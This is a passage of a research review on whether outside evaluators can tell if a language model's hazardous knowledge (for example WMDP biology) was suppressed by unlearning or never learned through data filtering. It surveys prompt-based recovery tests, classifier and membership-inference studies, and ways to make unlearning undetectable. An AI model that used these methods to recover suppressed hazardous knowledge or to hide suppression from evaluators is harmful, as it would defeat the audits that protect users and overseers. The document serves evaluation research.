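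An evaluator could test for such accidental gaps. If a developer filtered out virology, the model might do unusually badly on questions about minor sporting events that the pandemic cut short, even when the questions don't mention the pandemic. Neither unlearning nor refusal training would easily explain that. Nobody seems to have tried this test, and it would work only for events that few of the remaining documents describe.

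### What unlearning damages nearby

Rinberg and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with distance from the target topic in eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 584 subjects from the WMDP biology questions, found up to 1,000 neighbouring Wikipedia articles for each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write 352,961 multiple-choice questions. All eight versions lost the most accuracy near the target. The ELM version's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while the GradDiff version's stayed low throughout.

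ELM produced nearly the same curve on four base models, and RMU did on two, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the curve's shape could identify the unlearning method. That may be too optimistic for RMU, because they didn't test it on Mistral-7B, which RMU damaged almost everywhere in Gandikota and colleagues' experiment. The curve also depends on when training stops. Accuracy fell steadily during training with RMU, but with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

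Accuracy was much lower on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the nearest articles. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. The gap could be the sharp boundary that unlearning is supposed to leave around a removed topic, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Experts wrote the WMDP questions, while Claude wrote the others from Wikipedia. People given some of the easier generated questions without the source facts still got 46% to 48% right.

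The right answers to the generated questions are also unevenly distributed, with 82% at B or C and only 10% at A. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this shouldn't affect the difference between the original and unlearned models, because both face the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letters the model prefers. In Farrell and colleagues' experiment, RMU did change them, and the unlearned model chose A 62% of the time. A model that guessed A that often on these questions and spread its other guesses evenly would score about 18%, which would exaggerate the damage from unlearning.

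In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model answers worse after unlearning. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the answer isn't in the forget set. They generated harmless questions from keywords in the forget set, then had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 10.

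| Method | Nearby questions with the lowest grade | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| NPO with a retain set | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on the retain set | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 38.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% |

The original models never received the lowest grade on these questions. The forget set was biology papers in the RMU row and harmful requests in the others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But in every row the MMLU score barely reflected the damage, and an evaluator who relied on MMLU for controls would have missed it.

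The RMU model couldn't coherently answer a question about how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry. Many general science texts cover this, so a filtered model of the same size should be able to give at least a bland answer. A failure like this is therefore better evidence of unlearning than a failure on an obscure fact.

Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for failures more widely. The RMU model received the lowest grade on 98.7% of the 75 questions from this search. That figure doesn't measure how common the holes are, because the search kept only questions that the unlearned model had failed. A search like this would find weak spots in any model, so an evaluator should run it on comparable models too.

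Repairing the gaps that unlearning leaves in nearby knowledge can create new ones. Ko and colleagues added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning three times, using gradient ascent with mismatched answers. The share of nearby questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2%, then to 27.6%. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found similar unevenness in image classifiers, where an unlearned classifier could match a retrained one on average and still differ sharply on particular images.

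A broad forget set can also damage a model's knowledge of distant subjects. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) used RMU to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology as a whole. Its score on the MMLU subjects outside biology fell from 64.1% to 54.6%.

Vocabulary can matter for unlearned models as well as for models trained to refuse. Doshi and Cooper Stickland tested this by replacing technical terms with common words. On the WMDP computer-security questions, one rewording raised an RMU model's overall accuracy from 6.0% to 16.4%, counting unanswered questions as wrong, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 33.6% to 27.4%. These figures imply that the share it answered rose from about 18% to 60%. The technical terms had stopped the model from answering, but there is little sign that it knew the correct answers. A step in the curve plotted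 against shared terms therefore doesn't prove that a model was trained to refuse.

### Can a filter leave a sharp edge?

Suppose a model knows the anatomy of honeybees, the history of hives and the uses of wax, but nothing about keeping bees. Someone may have removed the topic after training. Documents about hives and wax often discuss beekeeping, so a filter that removed beekeeping from the training data should have removed much of the rest.

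This argument depends on the filter being crude. O'Brien and colleagues also built an "extra weak" filter, which required much higher classifier confidence to discard a document. It removed 0.94% of the general documents, about a ninth as many as the strong filter. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medicine but keep biology, and their token filters can drop one sentence from a document and leave the rest.

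In at least one released model, filtering the training data left a gap with fairly clear boundaries. ESM3-open is a protein model whose developers excluded many viral proteins from its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. The boundaries may be less clear in a model trained on text, because deciding whether a web page is about beekeeping is harder than labeling a protein as viral.

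Some methods fall between filtering and unlearning. Shilov and colleagues trained a model so that biology articles changed only a small reserved part of the network, then deleted that part. The resulting model was worse at biology than either of their filtered models, but better at medicine, chemistry and the environment than the model whose filter had removed those subjects too. It took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, as many as that strictly filtered model, while a model unlearned with RMU took only 50. So a model can do much worse on one topic than on related ones even when it retains little usable knowledge of that topic.

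*DETER* (2026) trains models against medical text during their original training. This also harmed their knowledge of biology, but less when the training targeted only the medical tokens. How far the loss spreads into related subjects therefore depends on the developer's choices as well as on the type of method.

A sharp boundary between what the model knows and what it doesn't is weak evidence of suppression, and it will become weaker as training-data filters improve. Gaps among well-known, harmless facts are stronger evidence, because a filter would have to remove many documents to produce them.

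### Deducing missing facts from their neighbours

A model can also work out facts it never read. If it knows that Maren Oduya was born in the same house as her brother, and that he was born in Tallow Bay, it can deduce her birthplace. If an answer follows from three neighbouring facts, and the model has an independent 80% chance of knowing each, it will know all three about 51% of the time (0.8³). A filtered model that reasons well might therefore answer many questions on the missing topic, and an evaluator could mistake those answers for suppressed memories.

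The same applies to unlearned models. Rinberg and colleagues cite Barez and colleagues' argument that a model can rebuild a removed ability from harmless pieces of knowledge. Removing the ability completely would require removing those pieces too, so some damage to neighbouring subjects may be unavoidable.

To measure what a model remembers, the evaluator should use facts that nobody could deduce, such as arbitrary names and dates. Deducible facts can help test for suppression. The evaluator checks that the model knows the neighbouring facts a conclusion depends on, then asks for that conclusion in a new conversation and lets the model reason. A model that never learned about beekeeping should deduce conclusions about it roughly as often as equally easy ones about cheese-making. If a model knows all the necessary facts but repeatedly fails to combine them when the conclusion is about beekeeping,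 and not for other topics, something is probably interfering with its answers.

As with other signs of interference, a filtered model with circuit breaking could show the same failures. Nobody seems to have run this test on filtered models, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

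## Supplying examples or the answer in the prompt

An evaluator can also put useful material in the prompt and see whether the model can use it. The examples test puts several solved questions before the target question, without revealing its answer. The open-book test adds a passage that states the answer. For Maren Oduya, the examples might give the birthplaces of other novelists, while the passage would say that she was born above a bakery in Tallow Bay.

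A large gain from adding examples to the prompt suggests suppression, because examples are supposed to bring suppressed knowledge back. But almost any model can find an answer in a passage, so in the open-book test, where the prompt contains the answer, failure is the suspicious result.

### Why a gain from examples looks suspicious

Showing a model other novelists' birthplaces as examples gives it no information about Oduya's. If the examples make its answers about her more accurate, the improvement presumably comes from something it had already learned. The examples might help it use that knowledge by making an ordinary answer more likely than a refusal or gibberish.

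In 2024, Doshi and Cooper Stickland put five solved questions before each test question. They wanted to encourage the models to answer at all, so they took the examples from 17 subjects such as law, physics and mathematics. The models had unlearned either biology as a whole or the WMDP topics, through RMU or LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model close to the original on the retain set.

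The table covers the five cases where examples worked better than any other change to the prompt, such as translation. Each cell gives the result without examples, then with them.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy with 25% credit for unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU, general biology | 7.4% → 25.9% | 16% → 48% | 47.2% → 53.5% | 28% → 39% |
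| Llama-3, LLMU, general biology | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% | 32% → 49% |
| Llama-3, RMU, general biology | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% | 29% → 40% |
| Llama-3, RMU, WMDP biology | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 27% → 29% |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP computer security | 10.6% → 24.1% | 27% → 65% | 39.8% → 37.3% | 29% → 33% |

The shares answered follow from the two published accuracies. The last column uses the same scoring rule as Jang and colleagues.

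On WMDP biology, the examples almost doubled the RMU model's accuracy, but mainly because it named a letter more often. When it did name one, it was hardly more likely to be right than before. If unanswered questions are given credit for guessing, the gain shrinks to two points, so there is little sign that the examples recovered biology knowledge.

The Llama-3 model unlearned with LLMU gives better evidence of hidden knowledge. With examples in the prompt, it answered three times as many questions and got 64.3% of them right, close to the original model's 69.6%. Without examples, it answered few questions but still got 57.2% of them right, so an evaluator who counted wrong and missing answers separately would have noticed the knowledge anyway.

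Doshi and Cooper Stickland's choice of models probably enlarged these gains. They looked for versions that scored below 20% without examples, counting unanswered questions as wrong. A model that guessed on every question would score about 25%, so this rule favoured models that often failed to give a letter, a fault that examples can easily fix. The table also shows only the best of the 17 sets of examples for each model. The experiment included no model that had never learned the material, so it can't show how much examples would raise such a model's score.

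### What ignorant models gain from examples

O'Brien and colleagues made that comparison by putting 16 solved questions, held out from the test, before the WMDP biology questions, three times for each model. The examples evidently helped the filtered models on multiple choice, because the team found filtering robust to them only when combined with circuit breaking. The filtered models were more robust on cloze questions.

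When the prompt included the examples, the filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered models with circuit breaking. An evaluator who took a high score as evidence of suppressed knowledge that the examples had recovered would therefore wrongly attribute suppression to the filtered models, which had never read most of the relevant documents, instead of the unfiltered models, which had.

When O'Brien and colleagues used a computer-optimised string instead of examples, the models with circuit breaking did better on average than the filtered models. A prompt may therefore be able to recover some of the knowledge that circuit breaking suppressed, though an optimised string can also add information.

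It isn't obvious why examples help a filtered model. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions probably isn't the reason, since extra practice raised scores by only about two points. O'Brien and colleagues think the models had already had enough practice, because their original training included over 28 million documents from Flan, a large collection of instructions and questions.

But the 16 examples come from the same test as the questions and share its quirks. The longest option is correct 46% of the time on the full WMDP biology test, so it would be correct in about seven of 16 random examples, compared with four if length made no difference. The 16 correct letters contain only 32 bits of information, which is far too little to specify the answers to 868 other questions but enough to convey a rule of thumb such as "prefer the longer, more careful option". Such a rule would explain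 why the filtered models held up better on cloze questions, where they never see the options together.

Examples can also show a model how to behave. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small chat models built by another team, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. When the prompt included examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model complied much more often than the unfiltered one. A model can copy a style of response, such as compliance, from examples, but it can't get Oduya's birthplace from examples about other people. The test should therefore use questions with precise answers.

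In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) ran an examples test with open-ended questions, so the models couldn't get clues from answer options. They used six methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to make three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. They put five solved questions on the same subject before each of 25 test questions, and counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the expected answer.

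Across the 53 unlearned models with results, the examples changed the score by between −12 and +8 percentage points, with an average gain of about 0.4 points, or a tenth of one question. The original models, which knew these subjects, gained only 0 to 12 points, so the small average gain doesn't show that the unlearned models had nothing left to recover.

Many of the unlearned models also had little to recover because they had lost little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between Llama-3's answers about Harry Potter and the expected wording was 0.062 before unlearning and 0.063 after RMU. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap to zero or nearly zero in all nine models it was used on, and the examples made no difference in those models.

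A test of 25 questions is also too short to detect a modest gain. If examples change the result on five questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the standard deviation of the score is about nine percentage points. Peleg and colleagues found that models whose internal activity about a subject was more scattered tended to do worse with examples (rank correlation about −0.5), but an outside evaluator can't measure that activity.

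### Giving the model the answer

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. They also told Claude which letter should be correct and asked it to avoid making the right answer the longest, which should make it harder to guess the answer from its position or length. They then tested each model with and without the abstracts.

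The unfiltered and filtered models both did well when the prompt included the abstracts. Circuit breaking impaired the ability to use them, so models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer.

Ignorance doesn't easily explain such a failure. Someone who has never heard of Maren Oduya can read that she was born in Tallow Bay and then say where she was born. The same holds for technical biology, where the filtered models lacked most of the background but still used the abstracts well.

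Interference explains the failure better. An abstract full of the topic's vocabulary can trigger the safeguard's scrambling just as a question can, so extra text that should help the model may instead add more triggers.

Scores on the LAMBADA test are some evidence against another possible explanation, general damage to reading. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that people can guess that word only after reading the whole passage. In EleutherAI's published scores, the unfiltered model got 47.1% right before circuit breaking and 45.8% afterwards, while the model with the strong filter went from 47.3% to 47.6%. These models could apparently still follow an ordinary passage, but LAMBADA isn't technical, so it is only a rough control for biology abstracts.

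Understanding a passage can also depend on background knowledge. The instructions to Claude called for questions that needed "solid background knowledge". A model that had not been trained on the basic terms might not connect a question with the relevant sentence. The filtered models still had school-level biology knowledge, but a much broader filter could remove enough vocabulary to cause false alarms, particularly in a small model.

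How often suppressed models fail this test should depend on the unlearning method. RMU should make passages hard to use, as circuit breaking does. A model with refusal or IDK training may decline even when the passage contains the answer, and ignorance is an equally poor explanation for that. After NPO or GradDiff, a model may still be able to copy an answer from a passage. The same may be true after ELM, which trains a model to respond like a novice, because a novice could also find the answer in the passage. Passing an open-book test is therefore weak evidence against suppression.

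### When a filtered model fails too

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their filtered models. The resulting models failed the open-book test in the same way, although they had never learned most of the material. Failing the test therefore shows that a model underwent a suppression procedure, but not that it had any knowledge to suppress.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking could become common, because each covers a weakness in the other. Filtering can't stop a model from using a document it finds through web search, and circuit breaking wears off quickly under further training. O'Brien and colleagues present the two as complementary for this reason. They also suggest that companies that keep their models on their own servers could instead leave the model able to read about the topic and give only trusted users a database on it. A filtered model set up that way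 would pass a test that supplies the information in the prompt.

How strongly a failed open-book test indicates suppression therefore depends on how often developers who filter also add circuit breaking. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of suppressed models fail the test, along with 80% of filtered models that have circuit breaking and 5% of those that don't. If a quarter of developers who filter also add circuit breaking, about 24% of filtered models will fail, and a failure raises the probability of suppression from 50% to 77%. If three quarters do, about 61% will fail, and a failure raises the probability only to 57%.

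How to interpret a failure also depends on what the developer has disclosed. If the developer says it only filtered the data, a failure is good evidence that this account is incomplete. If it has disclosed that it also used circuit breaking, a failure is expected and gives almost no evidence about whether the model once knew the topic.

The examples test doesn't solve this problem, because circuit breaking made the filtered models resistant to examples too. Retraining the model before an open-book test wouldn't solve it either, even if the evaluator could do that. After further training on the topic, every model that O'Brien and colleagues tested could use the abstracts, including those with both safeguards.

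### Running the tests with controls

For the examples test, the evaluator can ask the same 400 beekeeping questions with four different prompts. The first has no examples. The second has solved questions about an unrelated subject, such as tax law, which show the format but not the topic. The third has solved beekeeping questions. The fourth has the third prompt's examples with their answers shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary and layout but breaks the link between question and answer.

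These accuracies are invented:

| Examples in the prompt | Never-learned model | Suppressed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 27% |
| Tax law, right answers | 36% | 36% |
| Beekeeping, shuffled answers | 35% | 38% |
| Beekeeping, right answers | 41% | 55% |

The suppressed model gains 28 points in total. Tax-law examples account for nine of these, probably by getting it to follow the format. Correct beekeeping examples add the other 19, compared with five for the never-learned model. This 14-point difference is nearly three times the standard deviation from chance alone, about five points.

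Shuffling the answers in the examples also breaks the link between an option's length and its correctness. A model that learns from the correct examples to pick the longest option will score lower when the answers are shuffled, and the drop will look like evidence of knowledge. The evaluator should therefore choose examples in which the longest option is right about a quarter of the time. The evaluator can also repeat the test with cloze questions, because a gain that remains when the options are hidden is less likely to come from shortcuts.

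The examples mustn't give away related facts either. An example that places Oduya's school in Tallow Bay would make her birthplace easy to guess. As with rewording, the evaluator should average the results over several sets of examples and count missing answers separately.

For the open-book test, the evaluator should pair each beekeeping passage with a harmless one on another subject, such as cheese-making, that is the same length and has about as many technical terms. The evaluator should first check that comparable models score about the same on both sets. If those models score about 90% on both, and the suspect model scores 90% on cheese-making but 40% on beekeeping, poor reading comprehension can't explain the gap.

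The passages work best when they describe invented facts. For example, a passage could describe a made-up hive disease that turns the comb grey, followed by a question about the colour. No model can know this beforehand, so the test measures only whether the model can use what it reads. If the model fails, the evaluator can replace "hive", "comb" and other beekeeping terms in the passage with invented words. If the model can then answer, the vocabulary was probably triggering the interference, but this doesn't show what the model knows about real hive diseases.

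## How well classifiers separate forgotten from never-learned facts

The tests described so far look for patterns chosen in advance, such as a score below chance or a failed open-book question. A classifier, a small program trained on labelled examples, can find patterns that separate two groups even when they are too faint for a reader to notice, including combinations of features. If researchers know which facts a model kept, forgot or never saw, they can also measure how often the classifier is wrong. Several teams have done this, and their classifiers' accuracy ranges from chance to 99%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the classifiers had to tell apart.

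### Sorting invented actors into three groups

*SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to separate forgotten from never-learned facts, a competition. Its questions come from *FAME* (2026), the same team's dataset of 1,000 invented film actors, with 20 facts about each, in five languages. The competition used 800 actors, 200 each in Italian, Spanish, French and German. One of them, for example, is Lucrezia Bartoli, who comes from Florence and collects stamps.

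The organisers trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on some of the biographies, then applied one of five unlearning methods to each model. Three were gradient ascent, GradDiff and a variant of gradient ascent that keeps the model's other answers close to the original. The other two were preference optimisation, which encourages answers such as "I don't know", and ordinary further training. Competitors didn't know which method was used on each hidden model. They submitted code that took a model and a set of questions and labelled each actor as retained, forgotten or never seen. In a harder task, the code labelled each fact separately, and one actor's facts could have different labels.

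The competition scored each label by its F1. For the label "forgotten", precision is the share of a system's "forgotten" labels that are right, and recall is the share of forgotten actors that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 16 out of 100 actors are forgotten, and a system labels 20 as forgotten, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 40%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is about 0.44. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

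In the competition's data, 64% of the facts were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never seen. A system that assigned labels at random in those proportions would have a precision and recall of 16% for "forgotten", and so an F1 of 0.16. Its F1 would be 0.64 for "retained" and 0.20 for "never seen", which makes its macro-F1 0.333. Random guessing can't do better than this on average, because if a system guesses a label with true share s at frequency g, the label's F1 is about 2sg/(s + g), and the total over the three labels is highest when each g equals s.

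The table compares the winning system's results on whole actors with two ways of answering without looking at the model.

| System | Macro-F1 | Retained | Forgotten | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 1-billion model | 0.343 | 0.667 | 0.172 | 0.190 |
| Winner, 3-billion model | 0.356 | 0.674 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Random labels in the right proportions | 0.333 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Always "retained" | 0.260 | 0.780 | 0 | 0 |

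The winner beat random labels by only 0.010 and 0.023. On single facts it scored 0.335 and 0.334, which is no better than guessing.

Savelli and colleagues conclude that forgotten and never-seen facts are hard to tell apart. They also conclude that retained facts are fairly easy to identify, but their scores don't support this. Always answering "retained" gives an F1 of 0.780 on that label, higher than any system in the competition achieved. The systems scored well on retained facts mainly because most of the facts were retained.

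The systems could therefore barely separate facts that a model had learned and kept from facts it had never seen, which should be easier than separating forgotten facts from never-learned ones. Their failure at the harder task is thus only weak evidence that it is impossible. They probably struggled partly because the code received questions without the correct answers, so it couldn't check whether a model gave Florence as Bartoli's birthplace. An evaluator with an answer key could probably identify most of the retained facts, as long as the model had learned them properly. The key would help less in separating forgotten facts from never-learned ones, because a model usually gets both wrong.

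More access to the models didn't solve this. Three of the four teams that described their systems used internal activity, which an outside evaluator can't see. The fourth team's paper, Berta and Cerquitelli's *Eraserhead at SVELA*, used statistics of the scores the model gives to every possible next token, which is still more than most services provide. Their system beat the organisers' simple baseline in every test, but its macro-F1 on whole actors was 0.318 for the smaller model and 0.328 for the larger, below the 0.333 expected from random labels.

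The classifiers were slightly better at detecting forgotten facts after preference optimisation than after the other four methods, though the results for all five largely overlapped. Savelli and colleagues suggest that a trained "I don't know" is easier to recognise than an answer that has only become less likely. This is plausible, since models often invent an answer when they lack the knowledge.

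### Telling an unlearned model from its original

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, report much higher accuracy on a different task. Their classifiers predicted whether an answer came from an unlearned model or from the same model before unlearning, so guessing would be right half the time. The team used RMU and NPO to unlearn the WMDP topics from four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Some classifiers used the text of the answers, and others used the model's activity just before it is turned into word probabilities.

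Chen, Pal and colleagues found that classifiers were over 90% accurate at every model size on questions about the forgotten topics. This is expected for RMU, which often makes a model's text on those topics incoherent. More surprisingly, accuracy could also exceed 90% on unrelated questions, which the unlearned models answered fluently.

With text alone, however, RMU was harder to detect on unrelated questions. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a table of published results, gives these accuracies:

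| Model | Accuracy on MMLU questions after RMU |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% |

Paper Notes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* gives matching figures for classifiers that used text, and reports accuracy generally above 90% for those that used internal activity. NPO was easier to detect, presumably because it does more damage outside the forgotten topic. Classifiers using text alone detected it in Zephyr-7B with 99% to 100% accuracy on every kind of question.

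The choice of training questions also mattered. For Llama-3.1-8B, a text classifier trained half on WMDP answers and half on MMLU answers reached the 78.9% above. One trained only on WMDP answers got 95.5% on WMDP but 51.8% on MMLU, according to Paper Notes. The signs of unlearning in a model's answers apparently differ between the forgotten topic and other topics.

These figures measure how well a classifier separates an unlearned model from the original, which still had the knowledge, so they don't measure how well it separates suppressed from never-learned knowledge. On WMDP questions, a classifier might succeed by learning that the original model gives informed answers and the unlearned one doesn't. A model trained on filtered data would also give uninformed answers, so the same classifier could easily label it as unlearned.

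That explanation doesn't work for unrelated questions, since both models know the material. The result for Yi-34B is therefore better evidence that unlearning leaves a recognisable style. But ordinary further training, such as training a model to be more polite, can also change its style. A classifier trained only on answers from one model and its unlearned copy hasn't learned to tell these changes apart, so it might mistake a filtered model that has had ordinary further training for an unlearned one.

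Outside evaluators rarely have the original model, and any who did could test whether it answers questions about beekeeping correctly.

### Finding the forgotten question

The 99% figure comes from *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025). They made 258 unlearned models and tried to identify what each had forgotten. *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), a manuscript of the same study, shows how much access was needed to get the best result.

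In the main experiment, the team made Llama-2-7B forget a single question and answer by training it with GradDiff for 600 rounds. The attacker knew that the model had forgotten exactly one of five questions and had to identify it, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The model was supposed to keep answering the other four questions as before. The experiment therefore compared a forgotten fact with retained ones and included no never-learned facts.

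| What the attack used | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The answers, judged by GPT-4 | Text | 22.5% |
| The model's loss on each question | Probabilities | 19.8% |
| The change in that loss since before unlearning | Probabilities from the original and unlearned models | 49.3% |
| The size of the gradient | Weights | 40.5% |
| The gradient in the adapter layers compared with the other layers | Weights and separate adapter layers | 99.0% |

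The gradient is the set of changes that one more step of training would make to the model's weights. It tends to be unusually large for questions the model was made to forget. Mou and colleagues confined the unlearning to an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original network, and the best attack looked for questions whose gradient was concentrated in the adapter. A developer who merged the adapter into the main weights before release would probably make this attack much harder. Mou and colleagues succeeded 32.7% of the time when they used only the gradient outside the adapter.

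With access to the adapter, the attack's success rate hardly depended on the number of candidates and was still 98% with 1,000. The success rate of an attack that used only probabilities fell from 22% with five candidates to zero with 50.

GPT-4's 22.5% success rate is very close to guessing. Its published success rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 71, the number of models in this experiment that had forgotten a fact about one of TOFU's invented authors. If the rates were calculated from those models, GPT-4 found the forgotten question for 16 of them, while guessing would find it for about 14. GPT-4 couldn't have known the right answers about these authors, so it couldn't tell a plausible wrong answer from a correct one. When all five questions concerned the same author, it ranked the forgotten one in its top three 71.8% of the time, compared with 60% for guessing. That may be a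 weak sign of unlearning, but it is one of the best of six such results and could be luck.

### Why the results differ

Forgotten facts are much easier to separate from never-learned ones if you have the model's outputs from before unlearning, as an experiment on image classifiers shows. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) sorted pictures into forgotten, retained and unseen, using the model's probability for the correct label before and after unlearning. Their F1 over all the pictures ranged from 0.57 to 0.96, depending on the dataset and unlearning method.

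In some of these tests, the team "unlearned" by training a new model from scratch without the forgotten pictures. The new model had never seen them, so its outputs alone couldn't separate them from other unseen pictures. The method still scored 0.80 on the CIFAR-100 dataset, so the information that separated the two groups must have come from the original model. Fu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Hayes and colleagues that used only the unlearned model's outputs, which is close to the position of an outside evaluator. Those outputs were enough to identify retained items but not to separate forgotten items from unseen ones.

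Proposals for auditing also depend on the original model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) suggests adding a signal that an auditor can detect by comparing the original and unlearned models. It also suggests hiding the signal from ordinary users so that the audit doesn't reveal what the model forgot.

Even access to a model's internals may not be enough to separate forgotten from never-learned facts. Dingeto measured how often a model's internal activity pointed to the correct option among the wrong ones. The rate was 85% before unlearning and 39% after RMU for questions that Gemma 2 9B originally knew, and 35% for questions it had never reliably known. The difference between 39% and 35% is within the margin of error, and Dingeto concludes that the test can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had. Other internal signals might work better. Sun, Wei and Zou (2026),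 in *SMI*, argue with a proof that forgotten items occupy different positions in a model's internal space from items it never saw.

A few studies use models that never learned the material, but they rely on retraining. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German and then switched them to another language, to imitate children adopted abroad. When the models later relearned German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had heard only the later language. This is a good comparison of lost and never-learned knowledge, but it involves ordinary forgetting rather than suppression, and an evaluator who can only ask questions can't repeat the test.

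SVELA included never-seen facts, but put all three kinds of fact in the same model. Unlearning often affects neighbouring material, so a model made to forget some actors may also respond strangely to actors it never saw. The forgotten and never-seen actors would then look more alike than they would in two separate models. When an evaluator is deciding whether a developer filtered beekeeping out of the training data or unlearned it, a filtered model has had no unlearning that could distort its answers. SVELA may therefore understate how well an evaluator could detect suppression in a whole model.

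Knowing the unlearning method also helps. Chen, Pal and colleagues studied RMU and NPO, and Mou and colleagues designed their best attack around the adapter. The competitors in SVELA had to write code that worked for five methods without knowing which one had been used. An outside evaluator is in a similar position, and must also allow for unpublished methods.

The number of questions should also matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier's suspicion score averages a tenth of a standard deviation higher for forgotten facts than for never-learned ones. If the evaluator compares one question from each group, the forgotten one will score higher 53% of the time. Averaging the scores of 20 questions from each group raises this to 62%, and averaging 400 raises it to 92%. This assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which they rarely are. In SVELA, pooling 20 questions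 per actor raised the winner's score by only 0.008 and 0.022, so either the signal in each answer was tiny or the errors had a common cause.

Unlearning may be easier to detect in larger models. SVELA's models were very small, and its winner did slightly better on the larger one. In Chen, Pal and colleagues' experiments, Yi-34B was much easier to identify from its text than Zephyr-7B. But Qwen2.5-14B was slightly harder to identify than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and the four models differ in more than size. These results are weak evidence about leading models, which are far larger.

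### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested whether judges who see only answers can tell unlearned models from filtered ones. A proper test would start with pairs of matched models, one trained without documents about, say, beekeeping and the other trained on them and then made to forget them. Both would then receive the same final training as chat assistants, so that judges couldn't tell them apart by how polished their answers were.

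The organisers would hide the models behind identical interfaces and let each judge ask a fixed number of questions. Judges could be people, language models or trained classifiers. They should have an answer key and be free to choose their questions, because an evaluator would normally have both. Some would see only text, while others would also see answer probabilities, to measure how much the probabilities improve their judgments.

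The test should also hide the unlearning method. If the organisers release labelled examples of RMU and GradDiff for practice, some of the final models should use other methods, and the final topics should be new. Otherwise a classifier could succeed by recognising the gibberish that RMU models produce on a practice topic such as beekeeping, and that classifier would be of little use against a developer who used ELM on virology.

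The filtered group should also include a variety of models, with strong and weak filters, filters that work only in English, refusal training, and circuit breaking added as a precaution. These are the never-learned models most likely to cause false alarms. The organisers should report the results for them separately, since an overall accuracy figure could hide that judges mistook every filtered model with a safeguard for one whose knowledge had been suppressed.

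Most of the expense comes from the number of models needed. Asking one filtered model 10,000 questions measures that model precisely but gives little information about how often filtered models in general cause false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, judges would have to assess 59 independent filtered models without a single false alarm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Most research groups could not afford that many models at the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs.

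A version that needs less compute could use invented facts. Skow and colleagues' study of languages already produced hundreds of unlearned models, along with matching reference models that were never trained on the facts. Judges could compare these blind, and no model would have to be trained from scratch. However, the reference models share most of their training, so they wouldn't count as independent cases, and the unlearned models learned the facts only in a brief, late stage of training. The organisers could use this set to choose a method of judging and fix its cut-off. They could then test the method, unchanged, on O'Brien and colleagues' biology models and on a few new pairs of closely related models that differ in what they learned during their original training.

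## Whether unlearning can imitate a model that never learned

In Savelli and colleagues' competition, classifiers barely beat guessing at spotting forgotten facts, even though nobody had tried to hide the signs of unlearning. A developer who knew the signs could train the model until they disappeared. If this worked perfectly, the model would answer every question about beekeeping just as a model that never learned about it would, and no test based on answers could separate the two, even if one still held the knowledge.

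### Copying the answers of an ignorant model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came close to creating this ideal case. They trained a small model on everything and a reference model on everything except the forget set. They then trained the first model to reproduce the reference model's outputs, and tested how quickly each model could learn the skill that the forget set teaches.

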